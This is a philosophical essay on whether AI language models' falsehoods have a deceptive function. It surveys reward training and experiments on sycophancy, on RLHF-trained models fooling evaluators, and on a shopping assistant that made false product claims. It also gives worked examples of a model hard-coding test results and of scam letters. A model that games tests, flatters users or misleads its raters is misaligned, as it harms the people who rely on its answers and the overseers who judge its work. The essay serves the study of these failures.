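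The question is about the model's sentences, so we can leave the model's own function unsettled. If a man sprays WD-40 on a squeaking hinge, the spraying is for stopping the squeak, whatever WD-40 itself is for. Similarly, the company uses the model to produce each answer in order to inform a visitor. The answers can therefore have the function of informing people even if the model is only a text predictor.

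### A letter to order

A con man types the first half of a scam letter about a dead relative's money, planning to send whatever the model adds. The model writes that the bank will release the money once the reader pays a $400 fee. This sentence has the function of misleading readers because the con man produced it for that purpose. Using a model to write the letter is an ordinary way to carry out his plan, like dictating it to an assistant.

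The con man may never have thought of a fee. He wanted text that would fool the people he was writing to, and this time the fee was part of that text. The letter has its function as soon as he produces it, even if he never sends it.

If the model imitates a careless con man's slip, such as changing the relative's name halfway through a letter, the letter is defective for the con man, but the researcher studying how people write would have no reason to complain.

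The company with the website and a deceiver can also both have a purpose for the same sentence. Suppose the website lets visitors attach background notes to their questions and publishes the answers. A man who sells herbal tablets asks whether they cure arthritis and attaches a dozen made-up testimonials. The model continues in the same spirit, answering, "Yes, most people are free of pain within a month."

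The company set up the page so that its visitors would learn the truth, and the seller wrote his notes so that the same visitors would believe something false. Both helped produce the sentence for the sake of its effect on these readers, so it has two derived functions and can't perform both. In the booby-trap case, a single person's purpose conflicted with the function of the words. Here two people's purposes also conflict with each other, much as when an honest newspaper prints a false story that a press agent has planted.

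Artiga's theory allows this, since he says designers, makers and users agree in the central cases but may differ in others. We don't have to decide which function is the real one, because on the functional account a sentence can be deceptive whatever other functions it has.

### Prompts that describe a deceiver

Suppose a user types, "The following letter is by a con man who has never failed to fool a reader," because she is curious about what the model will write, not because she wants anyone to believe it. The model's letter may be more convincing than the con man's own. But her description only affects which text would be a good continuation. It doesn't give the letter a deceptive function, just as the novelist's description of Hale doesn't give one to his alibi.

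If she typed "Write a letter that will fool my grandmother" instead, little would change. A base model treats a command as text to continue, and it might well add a second command. Even if it writes the letter, she doesn't want her grandmother to be fooled.

A psychologist might show the same letter to volunteers to find out how many of them believe it. She does want them to be fooled until she explains the experiment ten minutes later, so the copies she hands out have a deceptive function. It doesn't matter that she means no harm, since some ordinary lies are kind.

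If the curious user leaves her letter on a public website and someone believes it, the letter has misled him without having the function of misleading. But someone can also use a thing by leaving it alone on purpose. In one of Artiga's examples, some plants come up naturally in a man's garden, and he deliberately doesn't cut them, knowing that his neighbour is allergic to them. Artiga says the plants now have the function of annoying the neighbour. Likewise, if the company discovers that the answer about the tablets is false and leaves it up so that visitors will go on believing it, the company has given the answer a deceptive function. The answer doesn't gain that function if it stays up only because nobody gets round to deleting it.

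The rule that somebody must currently want a reader to be fooled has an exception. According to *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014), artifacts can have proper functions if people copy them because earlier ones had certain effects. A prompt could be such an artifact. Suppose con men exchange prompts and keep reusing one that describes a brilliant swindler, because readers believe the letters it produces and pay. The prompt then has the direct function of getting a model to write letters that fool people, and so of fooling them.

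Suppose a student finds this prompt on a forum and tries it out of curiosity. She doesn't want anyone to be fooled, but by Roloff's conditions her letter has the derived function of fooling its readers, because the prompt has that function and produced the letter in the usual way. She is in the same position as the gang's honest clerk. The letter's function still depends on people, namely the con men who chose which prompt to copy.

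### Is the deception only in the people?

Someone might object that none of this makes the model's falsehoods deceptive, because the con man and the seller of tablets are the ones deceiving people and the model is only their writing tool, like a pen.

A con man who uses a base model to fool readers doesn't give any component inside it the function of fooling them, just as, in Artiga's example, a coin is still a coin if I intend to use it as a screwdriver. By the standard that Grzankowski and colleagues apply to WD-40, the con man would also have to adjust the model to make it better at fooling readers, which would be a further stage of training.

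But the letter is not the model, and a derived function belongs to the product. If a function that comes from a person belonged only to that person, Anna's email wouldn't have a deceptive function either, because its function came entirely from her. The same would be true of nearly every written lie.

A more radical objector could deny that intentions give things functions in the same sense that natural selection does. Millikan sees no interesting theoretical line between biological purposes and the purposes in people's intentions. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that there are such lines, and that a person's purposes don't reduce to the functions of the brain mechanisms behind them, even with the help of derived functions. If so, the con man's letter has a different kind of purpose from a heart. But the letter is still for fooling its readers, and Artiga and Paternotte count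 an intention to mislead as a source of deceptive function.

The comparison with a pen also leaves out how much the model contributes. The con man may have no idea what would persuade a stranger to pay, and may rely on the model for all the words, which a pen can't supply. But supplying the words need not make the model the deceiver. Suppose he instead hires a ghostwriter and tells her that the letter is a prop for a film. She works out what a lonely reader would want to hear and writes a very persuasive letter. All the skill is hers, and she isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the letter is still meant to fool the people he sends it to.

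## What changes when training rewards effects on readers?

When the seller of herbal tablets got a model to write "Yes, most people are free of pain within a month," the answer was deceptive because he wanted readers to believe it. But a model could also come to write this sentence when nobody wants to mislead anyone. Suppose a company that wants honest answers pays people to rate what its model writes. The raters can't tell whether the tablets work. Many believe the sentence and approve of it, so training makes the model more likely to write it. The model then writes the sentence partly because its earlier sentences gave raters false beliefs.

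### How a judgement becomes an update

Williams describes a form of preference training that OpenAI's models have gone through since GPT-3.5. Reviewers see pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Engineers use these preferences to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number called the reward. The reward model stands in for the reviewers, so the training program can rate far more text than people could read. The program then adjusts the language model to get higher rewards while keeping its writing fairly close to what it was before.

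Suppose a user asks whether the tablets cure arthritis, and the model can give only two answers. One is true and hedged: "A few people report some relief, but there's no good evidence that they work." The other is the seller's confident, false claim. A softmax function converts the answers' scores into probabilities, which both start at 0.5. The reward for each answer is the share of raters who approve of it.

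The program wants, so to speak, the highest average reward. If it raises one answer's score slightly, that answer's probability p goes up by p × (1 − p) times the increase, and the other answer loses the same amount of probability. The average reward therefore rises if the answer earns more than the average and falls if it earns less. Working out the slope gives the change to each score:

change in score = probability × (reward − average reward)

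In practice the program takes a much smaller step in this direction, and it adjusts the parameters that produce every token of the answer instead of a single score.

Suppose 40 per cent of raters approve of the hedged answer and 60 per cent approve of the misleading one. The average reward is 0.5, so the misleading answer's score changes by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.05. Now suppose the company gives its raters a summary of the clinical trials, and approval of the misleading answer falls to 10 per cent. The average reward is then 0.25, and the misleading answer's score changes by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.25) = −0.075.

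| Answer | Approval, raters can't check | Change in score | Approval, raters can check | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged and true | 40% | −0.05 | 40% | +0.075 |
| Confident and misleading | 60% | +0.05 | 10% | −0.075 |

When the model learned to predict Anna's reply to her manager, the update would have been the same whether he believed her or not. When training rewards effects on readers, their reaction is part of the formula for the update. The point at which training stops changing the model also differs. If 60 per cent of the people in a training text had written that the tablets work, pretraining would bring the model's probability of writing this to 0.6 and leave it there. The reward update keeps raising the probability of the answer that gets more reward for as long as the rewards differ. One full step takes the misleading answer from 0.5 to about 0.525, and after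 about 33 steps it reaches 0.9. Without the requirement to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the model would end up writing that answer practically every time.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) also describes a newer method, Direct Preference Optimization. Without using a reward model, it directly raises the probability of the response that people preferred and lowers that of the one they rejected. Readers' judgements therefore still determine which answers become more likely.

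### Fooled raters and pleased raters

When raters saw the trial results, approval of the misleading answer fell from 60 to 10 per cent, so most of the original approval depended on raters not knowing the answer was false. If they had known, the program would have made the answer less likely. In Sober's terms, the reward selected the answer for misleading people.

A false answer can be highly rated without having a deceptive function. Suppose raters who had seen the trial results still approved of the answer 60 per cent of the time because it was short and friendly. The program would raise its score by the same 0.05, and users would get the same falsehood just as often, but fooling people would not have contributed to the increase. The answer would be like the begging letter that made money through pity.

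Raters may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose that, of every 100 raters, 10 approve of the misleading answer even though they know it is false, 35 approve because they already believed in the tablets, and 15 approve because the answer convinced them. Without those 15, the answer would have 45 per cent against 40, and its score would rise by 0.0125 instead of 0.05. So three quarters of the increase comes from raters whom the answer fooled.

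The 35 raters who already believed in the tablets are harder to classify. The misleading answer gave them no new belief, but Artiga and Paternotte also count something as deceptive if its function is to keep someone from acquiring information. If the hedged answer would have changed these raters' minds, the misleading one got their approval partly by leaving them in error. If they would have gone on believing in the tablets whatever they read, it only pleased them.

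One could still describe the selected effect more neutrally. On most questions, the most convincing answer is probably also true, and raters reward those answers too. Perhaps the model has learned to write whatever raters find convincing, whether or not it is true. Millikan recommends the most general description that still explains how a thing works, so the function might be to convince rather than to mislead.

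I think this is right about the general function, but it doesn't settle the function on a particular question. A general function gives rise to an adapted one in each particular case, as with the chameleon on its brown branch. If the general function is to convince raters, then on a question where the truth convinces fewer of them, the adapted function is to produce a false belief. An honest mistake also produces a false belief, but it fails to perform its function, whereas the model's answer about the tablets performs its function when it convinces somebody. The case for calling this misleading, and not just convincing, is strongest where a true answer competed with the false one and lost because raters couldn't tell the difference.

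### A deceptive function without a deceiver

The reward strengthened a disposition to give confident assurances in reply to questions like the one about the tablets. If it did so because such assurances fooled raters, the disposition has the selected function of fooling readers. Someone could still doubt that gradient descent is selection, but the case for selection is stronger here than it was for pretraining, because the model writes rival answers, raters or their stand-in respond to them, and some answers gain probability at the expense of others.

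Each output then has a derived function. Suppose a user asks about a copper bracelet and the model writes, "Most people notice a difference within a week," a sentence no rater has seen. By Roloff's conditions, the disposition has the functions of producing confident assurances and thereby getting readers to believe them. Because the disposition produced this sentence in its usual way, the sentence has the derived function of misleading its reader, even if this reader doesn't believe it.

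The company wants its customers to learn the truth, which gives the same sentence the function of informing them. The two functions conflict, as they did when the seller attached his testimonials, but this time no person intends the deception, just as the Venetian women who used belladonna didn't mean to mislead anyone.

The reward model complicates this because it rates many answers that no person has read. If it gives the bracelet answer a high reward because raters believed similar answers, their false beliefs still indirectly help to explain the result. But suppose that, because of an accident in its training examples, it also gives high rewards to any answer containing a percentage. The language model will start inventing percentages. Some of them will mislead users, but misleading people isn't the function of this habit, because no rater's false belief helped to strengthen it.

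### Example answers and automatic tests

Not all training after pretraining rewards effects on readers. In instruction tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, engineers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to answer a question rather than merely continue the text. This training reduces the difference between the model's predictions and the example response, much as in pretraining. If a worker writes an example saying that the tablets cure arthritis, the model still learns to copy the claim. The update is the same whether the worker was lying or mistaken, and whether or not anyone believed the example.

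A copied example could have a deceptive function for the same reasons as other copied text. If the company collected its examples by keeping the answers that had fooled the most customers, their wording would have been kept because it deceived people, like the con men's more successful sentence about the fee. Otherwise, instruction tuning doesn't seem to add a deceptive function. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it might give a model functions concerned with the world, because following an instruction often requires keeping track of facts. That may be so, but a model can keep track of facts without having the function of affecting what a reader believes.

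Training can use the same reward update with an automatic test instead of a reader. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and a test runs the program on five lists that the model can see. When the model tries to write a real sorting program, it passes 70 per cent of the time, because the model makes slips. A program that stores the right results for the five lists always passes. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and the model tries each approach with a probability of 0.5, the average reward is 0.85, and the score for the cheating program rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.075. The reward favours cheating because it passes the test, but nobody is fooled, since the test has no beliefs about sorting.

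The model might add the comment "This sorts any list" to the cheating program. The comment is false and could mislead whoever uses the program, but the test doesn't check comments, so the reward is the same without it. This training therefore doesn't give the comment a deceptive function. If the company also has people read the comments and approve the programs, the model may start to get rewards because readers believe the comment, and the comment can then acquire a deceptive function.

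A company can also have another language model judge the answers. Whether the judge is more like a test or a reader depends on whether it can be misled. Thormann's g-beliefs require so little that the judge may well have them, and a disposition that is rewarded because it gives the judge a false g-belief could have the function of misleading the judge. Showing that the disposition has the function of misleading people would take a further argument.

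### What each stage gives a model

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask instead whether a language model's internal states can be about anything outside language. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, and that a history of selection or learning have given it the function of carrying that information. Text carries such information indirectly, because the people who wrote it dealt with the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by doing so, to explain how its states could acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

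"Do Lies Copied by Pretrained Language Models Have a Deceptive Function?" identifies preference training as the clearest source of ultimate functions. In its toy example, judges compare responses and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and the training program adjusts the model to fit those preferences. The states that persist do so because they help the model get the facts right. The model can still make mistakes, since a state may have the function of tracking a fact and fail to track it.

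The example assumes that the raters can recognise the truth. Those who have read the clinical trials can, so the update favours the true answer about the tablets. Raters who haven't read them may try to reward truth but end up rewarding what they believe. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning, the states that persist would then have the function of tracking what raters will accept. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the similar possibility that a model may track what matters for reward without dividing up the world as people do.

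They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model that tracks the situation can predict the descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. They expect this only in limited domains, such as board games, where strict rules govern the text.

They also suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can give a model a new standard to meet while it runs, without changing its parameters. Suppose a prompt contains twenty scam letters, each marked "paid" or "ignored", and asks for another one marked "paid". On their view, the prompt might select patterns of activity in the model that serve the task. The new letter would then be shaped partly by the old letters' success in fooling readers. But nobody has reacted to the new letter, so this is more like copying a successful letter than earning a reward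 for fooling a rater.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If I'm not a head chef, there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am, but there is something wrong with believing it. They grant for the sake of argument that a pretrained model has states that represent the world. But those states are supposed to help predict text, and a simpler, false picture of the world might do this better. So pretraining alone doesn't give a model beliefs. Human feedback that rewards truthfulness can, because it makes truth part of what the states are for.

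On the traditional definition, a liar must believe that what he says is false, and Thormann's strategic deceiver must have a g-belief to that effect. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a model with only pretraining can't lie in the traditional sense, because it has no beliefs. Rewards for truthfulness could give it the beliefs it needs to lie, and rewards from raters it has fooled could give its answers the function of misleading. The functional account requires only the function, so a model could have a disposition whose function is to fool readers about the tablets without having any view about whether they work.

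On Williams's account of success, the same mechanism can succeed by the standard of one stage of training and fail by the standard of another. He reports an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name a country's capital. The models did this partly by adding a particular vector, a list of numbers, to their internal state. When the researchers added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the state for China, the answer tended to become "Beijing", though the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Pretraining could keep this mechanism because people usually write the true capital.

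In Williams's example, Poland's capital moves to Kraków, but "Warsaw" still succeeds by the standard of pretraining. If the model had also been trained on the preferences of raters who knew the capital and approved of "Warsaw" because it was true, that answer would now fail. If the raters had approved of whatever sounded right to them, "Warsaw" would still succeed with every reader who didn't know about the move.

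According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the internal states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and later training redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. On this view, neither stage directs the model at the facts themselves. This fits the raters who couldn't check the tablets, since they could supply only what they believed. It fits less well when the company gives the raters the trial results, because the facts about the tablets then explain what the raters believe and so which answer wins. The facts still reach the model only through the raters' beliefs, but that needn't stop the model from representing them, just as I can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though its reading reaches me only through my eyes.

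If reward training only steered a model towards beliefs people already hold, it would teach the model to repeat their errors. The model's answers acquire the function of fooling people only if they earn rewards by changing what raters believe or by keeping them from finding something out.

### Can a small later stage matter so much?

Pretraining usually takes far more time, money and computing than any later training, so Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a model has meaningful states. People who used GPT-3 as a chatbot before it had any further training already found it impressive, and it beat earlier models that had received such training. He says this performance makes us ask whether models mean anything, so it would be strange if the answer depended on something that contributes so little to it.

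Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate. Many simple animals have internal states with meaning, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having such states. So a procedure that barely improves a model's performance can still change the standards by which its states succeed or fail. They also note in their blog post that this later training has become increasingly central to what models can do, which makes "marginal" a less accurate description than it was.

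The reply is stronger for deception than for meaning. Anna's lie takes about as much skill and effort as the same email written in good faith, but nobody thinks the difference between them is too small to matter. Grindrod could accept this and still hold that a model's words get their meaning without reward training, because such training could supply something else.

Still, his doubt points to a real difficulty. The model could already write the misleading answer about the tablets before anyone rated it, and reward training made it do so more often. Suppose the probability of that answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Out of a hundred users who ask about the tablets, ninety now get the falsehood, but fifty would have got it anyway. It seems strange to say that all ninety answers are there to fool people.

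The same thing happens in evolution. A mutation may become common by luck and then spread further because it helps its bearers. We attribute a function to every copy, not just the later ones, because selection explains why the trait is as common as it now is, and every copy belongs to the lineage that selection favoured. Likewise, all ninety answers come from a disposition that is as strong as it now is because its answers fooled raters.

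This is less convincing when the reward has had very little effect. After one step, the probability of the misleading answer is 0.525, so of every hundred users, fifty-two or fifty-three get it, and about fifty of those would have got it without any reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even a brief learning history would begin to establish new functions, and "begin" seems to be the right word. Millikan's rough definition requires only that an item exist partly because earlier ones had the effect, and doesn't specify how large a part is enough.

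### Two models, one falsehood

Suppose a base model and a reward-trained model both write, "Yes, most people are free of pain within a month." The base model writes it because people who sell tablets write such things, while the reward-trained model writes it because raters believed it. On the historical account, only the reward-trained model's sentence has the function of misleading its reader, even though the same people would believe both.

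Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a more extreme case, which they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model goes through both pretraining and preference training. Another has only pretraining but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters. They conclude that the states that preference training connected to the world in the ordinary model have no such connection in the lucky one. If the ordinary model's raters were fooled, the same reasoning implies that only its answer about the tablets is deceptive, even though the two models give the same answers to every question with the same probabilities.

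One objection is that if the two models behave identically, their histories can't make only one of them deceptive. The historical theorist can reply that a thing's function doesn't depend on what it does now, as the case of the accidental double showed, and that the two histories explain different things. The ordinary model gives the falsehood rather than the hedged truth partly because raters couldn't check it, and giving them the trial results would have produced a different model. The lucky model's answer has nothing to do with whether raters can check it. The theorist can also point out that such coincidences don't happen, since in practice a history of fooling raters will leave traces in how a model answers other questions.

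I think the reply successfully defends the definition, but it limits what we can learn from a model's function. The function explains why a model writes as it does and gives us a reason to expect certain behaviour elsewhere. Once we know exactly how the model behaves, though, the function adds nothing to our predictions. A patient deciding whether to trust an answer about tablets gains nothing from learning that it comes from the lucky model, since she is just as likely to stop taking her medicine.

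*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) makes a similar complaint about theories that ground a model's representations in its training. It argues that researchers who study the inside of models mostly want to predict and prevent failures in the tasks people now use them for, and that the history of training is largely irrelevant to this. It proposes "deployment functions" instead, which a system has because people design, deploy or use it for something. The system's parts get their functions from what they contribute to this use, even if nobody knows about the contribution. For example, certain minerals in Roman concrete form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete withstand seawater, as its makers intended.

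This account treats the two models alike. If a company offers both to people who want to know whether tablets work, both have the function of informing, and both have malfunctioned. But it can't distinguish a model that gives false answers because its raters were ignorant from one that gives them because its training text contained many advertisements. On this account, neither model's answers would be deceptive unless somebody used the model to deceive. If "deceptive" is meant to describe falsehoods that persist because people fall for them, whether or not anyone wants this, deployment functions don't determine which falsehoods are deceptive.

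The reward update raises a further problem for the historical account, similar to Søgaard's case of a model that feedback leaves unchanged. Suppose pretraining has already made a model give the misleading answer every time. The average reward then equals the reward for that answer, so the answer's score changes by 1 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0, even though raters believe the answer and approve of it. On the historical account, the same raters would therefore give a deceptive function to a model that misled people half the time, but not to one that always misled them.

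The historical theorist might say that the reward still preserves the disposition, since any drift towards the hedged answer would lower the average reward and the program would correct it. Biologists do recognise selection that maintains a trait by removing departures from it. But here there were no departures to remove, so the theorist has to rely on what the program would have done, when the definition was supposed to concern what actually happened. If he considers only what did happen, he has to accept that how deceptive a model's answers are can depend on how much room its earlier training left for improvement.

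## What do experiments show about models before and after reward training?

A model may write a convincing false sentence because pretraining made it probable, since people often write it, or because reward training strengthened it, since raters believed it. It is hard to tell which from the sentence alone. People repeat what convinces them, so the most common falsehood on a subject is often also the most convincing.

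The two explanations make different predictions only when the most common falsehood isn't the most convincing one. Suppose thousands of sales pages claim that the herbal tablets "flush the toxins out of your joints", but hardly anyone believes it. A few pages make another false claim, that the tablets slow the loss of cartilage and take six weeks to work, and most people who read it believe it. A model that writes what is likely in human text should favour the toxin claim, while one that was rewarded when it convinced people should favour the cartilage claim. The experiments closest to this test had other aims, and they only partly separate how likely a claim is in human text from how convincing it is.

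### Falsehoods that people often write

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The models were GPT-3 and others that had only learned to predict text, plus one family with further training in answering questions. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 per cent of the questions he tried. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 per cent.

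Larger models usually do better on tests, but they did worse on TruthfulQA. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the model's training text. A larger model predicts human text better, so it should produce more of these falsehoods.

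Large models might instead have done worse because of some other feature of the questions, since Lin and colleagues had thrown out many that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right. To check this, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Truthfulness also fell with size in a family of models that they hadn't used to choose the questions, where the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

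These results are what we would expect if a base model's function is to predict text. But Lin and colleagues scored only whether the answers were true. They inferred that the false answers were common in the training text and didn't measure how many readers would believe them. The test therefore can't show whether the models gave those answers because they were common or because readers would believe them.

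It also cannot show whether the answers inherited a deceptive function. People may have passed on the superstition about mirrors because they believed it, or because it is fun to say when somebody breaks one, and the model would write the same answer in either case.

### Agreeing with the user

A model may also write a falsehood because the user has said he believes it. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many attribute it to preference training, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. If they are right, base models shouldn't be sycophantic.

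Experiments have given inconsistent evidence on whether language models are sycophantic before reward training, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Jason Wei and colleagues, however, found it in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM.

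In Perez's test, the user describes his background and beliefs, then asks a question on which people disagree. A base model could agree with him just by continuing the text. If a page begins with a man saying he is a lifelong conservative and then turns to taxes, the opinion that follows is most likely conservative.

Yao and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, twice the probability of B, and someone adds "I think the answer is B" to the question, which multiplies the odds of B against C by 2.7. B is now more probable than C, so the model changes its answer. The same sentence might shift the odds just as much in a model that gives C a hundred times the probability of B, but that model would still answer C, and would look less sycophantic only because it was more confident in C to begin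 with.

They therefore measured how far such sentences shifted the odds in 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training changed the size of such differences but rarely their direction. Yao and colleagues compared each base model with its released descendants on ten pairs of sentences and four sets of questions, and the direction agreed in 196 of 200 cases. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no support to B, but it still had between half and all of the professor's effect. These results are consistent with text prediction, because an option that somebody has just mentioned is more likely to come up again, and a page that quotes a professor's answer will probably go on to give the same one.

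The result was different when a model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers, while the versions with later training gave up correct answers more often. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where their confidence had been lowest. The user gives no reason, so the only new information is that he disagrees.

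The results don't consistently support the idea that preference training taught the models to give in because raters liked it. In one family, Tülu 3, the version that had learned only from example answers gave in most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In another, OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Yao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, mainly on fairly small models, so results may differ in longer conversations.

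*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also compared stages of training, using three families of models and three tests of sycophancy. For the test based on Perez's questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user's opinion.

| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
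| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All three models agreed with the user more after training on example answers. Across three tests and three model families, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. OLMo 3's agreement rose another 11.7 points in its last training stage, which rewards answers that pass a check. To the extent that this check is automatic, readers' approval cannot explain the rise.

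Another of their tests seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. Base models gave up correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, more often than the same models did after learning from examples. But here the pressure came from a series of rebuttals with reasons and citations, and base models tend to follow claims in the preceding text. Their scores are also less reliable, because they often go on to invent questions of their own.

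*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests why preference training might increase agreement in one model and not in another. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is preference training that uses a reward model. The paper proves, for an idealised version of RLHF, that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the model's highly rewarded answers before training. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers agree with a user's mistake. This training will make agreement more common if 15 of the 20 best-rated answers agree with the mistake, but not if only 3 do.

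A model that learned to agree from example answers was copying, and whether its agreement has a further function depends on how those examples came to be in its training data. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that is associated with sycophancy, and the sets of training text that activated it most strongly were all example answers. Engineers might have collected such examples from an older chatbot that raters had rewarded for agreeing with them, or written flattering ones because they thought they were polite. The model's scores could be the same in either case.

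### Answers that fool their evaluators

Sycophancy usually leaves a person with a mistake they already had. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for answers that give readers new false beliefs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained a base model to imitate example answers, then gave it reward training. One of their reward models had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

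Wen and colleagues found that reward training did little to make the model more accurate but made its mistakes harder to spot. Evaluators accepted 47 per cent of its wrong answers before training and 70 per cent after. The share rose from 41 to 65 per cent with a reward model made specially for the task, and from 30 to 48 per cent on a programming task. The model invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant, whereas afterwards it made up convincing statistics. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled people far less often.

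This evidence that reward training selects answers for fooling readers may be weaker than it looks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article on work by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to more than 85 per cent of the questions. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

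The critics repeated the training that used the reward model based on Chatbot Arena, but with a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign that the model was earning rewards at the expense of correct answers. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or the other version of the story task. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that the original experiment shows this happening under normal conditions.

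Their criticism weakens the experiment as evidence about how companies usually train models, but it does less to undermine the idea that reward favours convincing falsehoods when the judge can't check them. A reward model that hasn't seen the story is in much the same position as raters who haven't seen the clinical trials of the tablets.

The evaluators' mistakes also don't show that the model's answers had the function of fooling people, because the evaluators accepted the wrong answers after training had finished. During training, the answers had to satisfy the reward model, which had learned from other people's judgements. Those people may have been right about most of the arguments they accepted. The reward model could then have learned what a good argument usually sounds like, and the language model could have learned to produce arguments that sound good but aren't. In that case, the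 function of its answers was to satisfy the reward model, and fooling people was a side effect.

The programming task shows this more clearly because its reward didn't use a reward model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that the student evaluators wrote. The students came to believe that these programs were correct, but the reward in training hadn't depended on anyone's false belief.

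### A shop assistant that wants good ratings, so to speak

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, varied what the judge knew, much as the company did when it gave its raters the trial results. They trained a model to advise shoppers, with another language model playing the customer. Only the adviser could see a table of three products' features, so the customer had to ask about them. The customer talked to the adviser, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred.

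In one version of the training, the customer judged the conversation before finding out whether the product was what it wanted. Its satisfaction rose during training, but the value of its purchases fell below zero, so it would have done better to buy nothing. In the other version, the customer found out before judging, and both satisfaction and value rose. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution when none was on offer. The model from the first version told it that two televisions had 8K, while the model from the second told it that none did.

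In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then measured how often the assistant made false claims about the cheapest product. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training on the customer's immediate ratings.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
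| The product had the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| The information was missing | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The exact figures depend on how another language model classified the claims. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the assistant "believed" from the probabilities it assigned to answers to multiple-choice questions. These estimates had changed much less than its claims. They conclude that training weakened the link between the assistant's information and what it told customers more than it confused the assistant about the products.

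Both versions of the training began with the same model and differed in what the customer knew when it gave its judgement, so the likelihood of such claims in human text can't explain why their results differed. The false claims earned high ratings only while the customer didn't know they were false, which is good evidence that the training selected them for misleading the customer.

But the customer was a language model, so whether the false claims have the function of misleading people depends on how closely it represents real customers. Liang and colleagues found that people got better results and were more satisfied when they used the assistant trained on the simulated customer's hindsight judgments, but these people played no part in the training.

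The assistant could also mislead without saying anything false, for example by mentioning a fund's strong returns and leaving out its high risks. Such a misleading truth lowered the value of a customer's choice by about 0.49 before training on immediate ratings and about 0.89 after, on a scale where buying the wrong product scored −1 and the best possible purchase scored 1. TruthfulQA would count such an answer as true, but it can still be deceptive on the functional account.

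### Bluffing when it can't help

Researchers can also test whether a model's falsehoods depend on their effects by changing how a message can affect its reader. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight released models play a simple game for points. In the main version, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message before that player chose. One player gained when the choices matched and the other when they differed, so the model could gain by misreporting its choice, though nobody asked it to lie.

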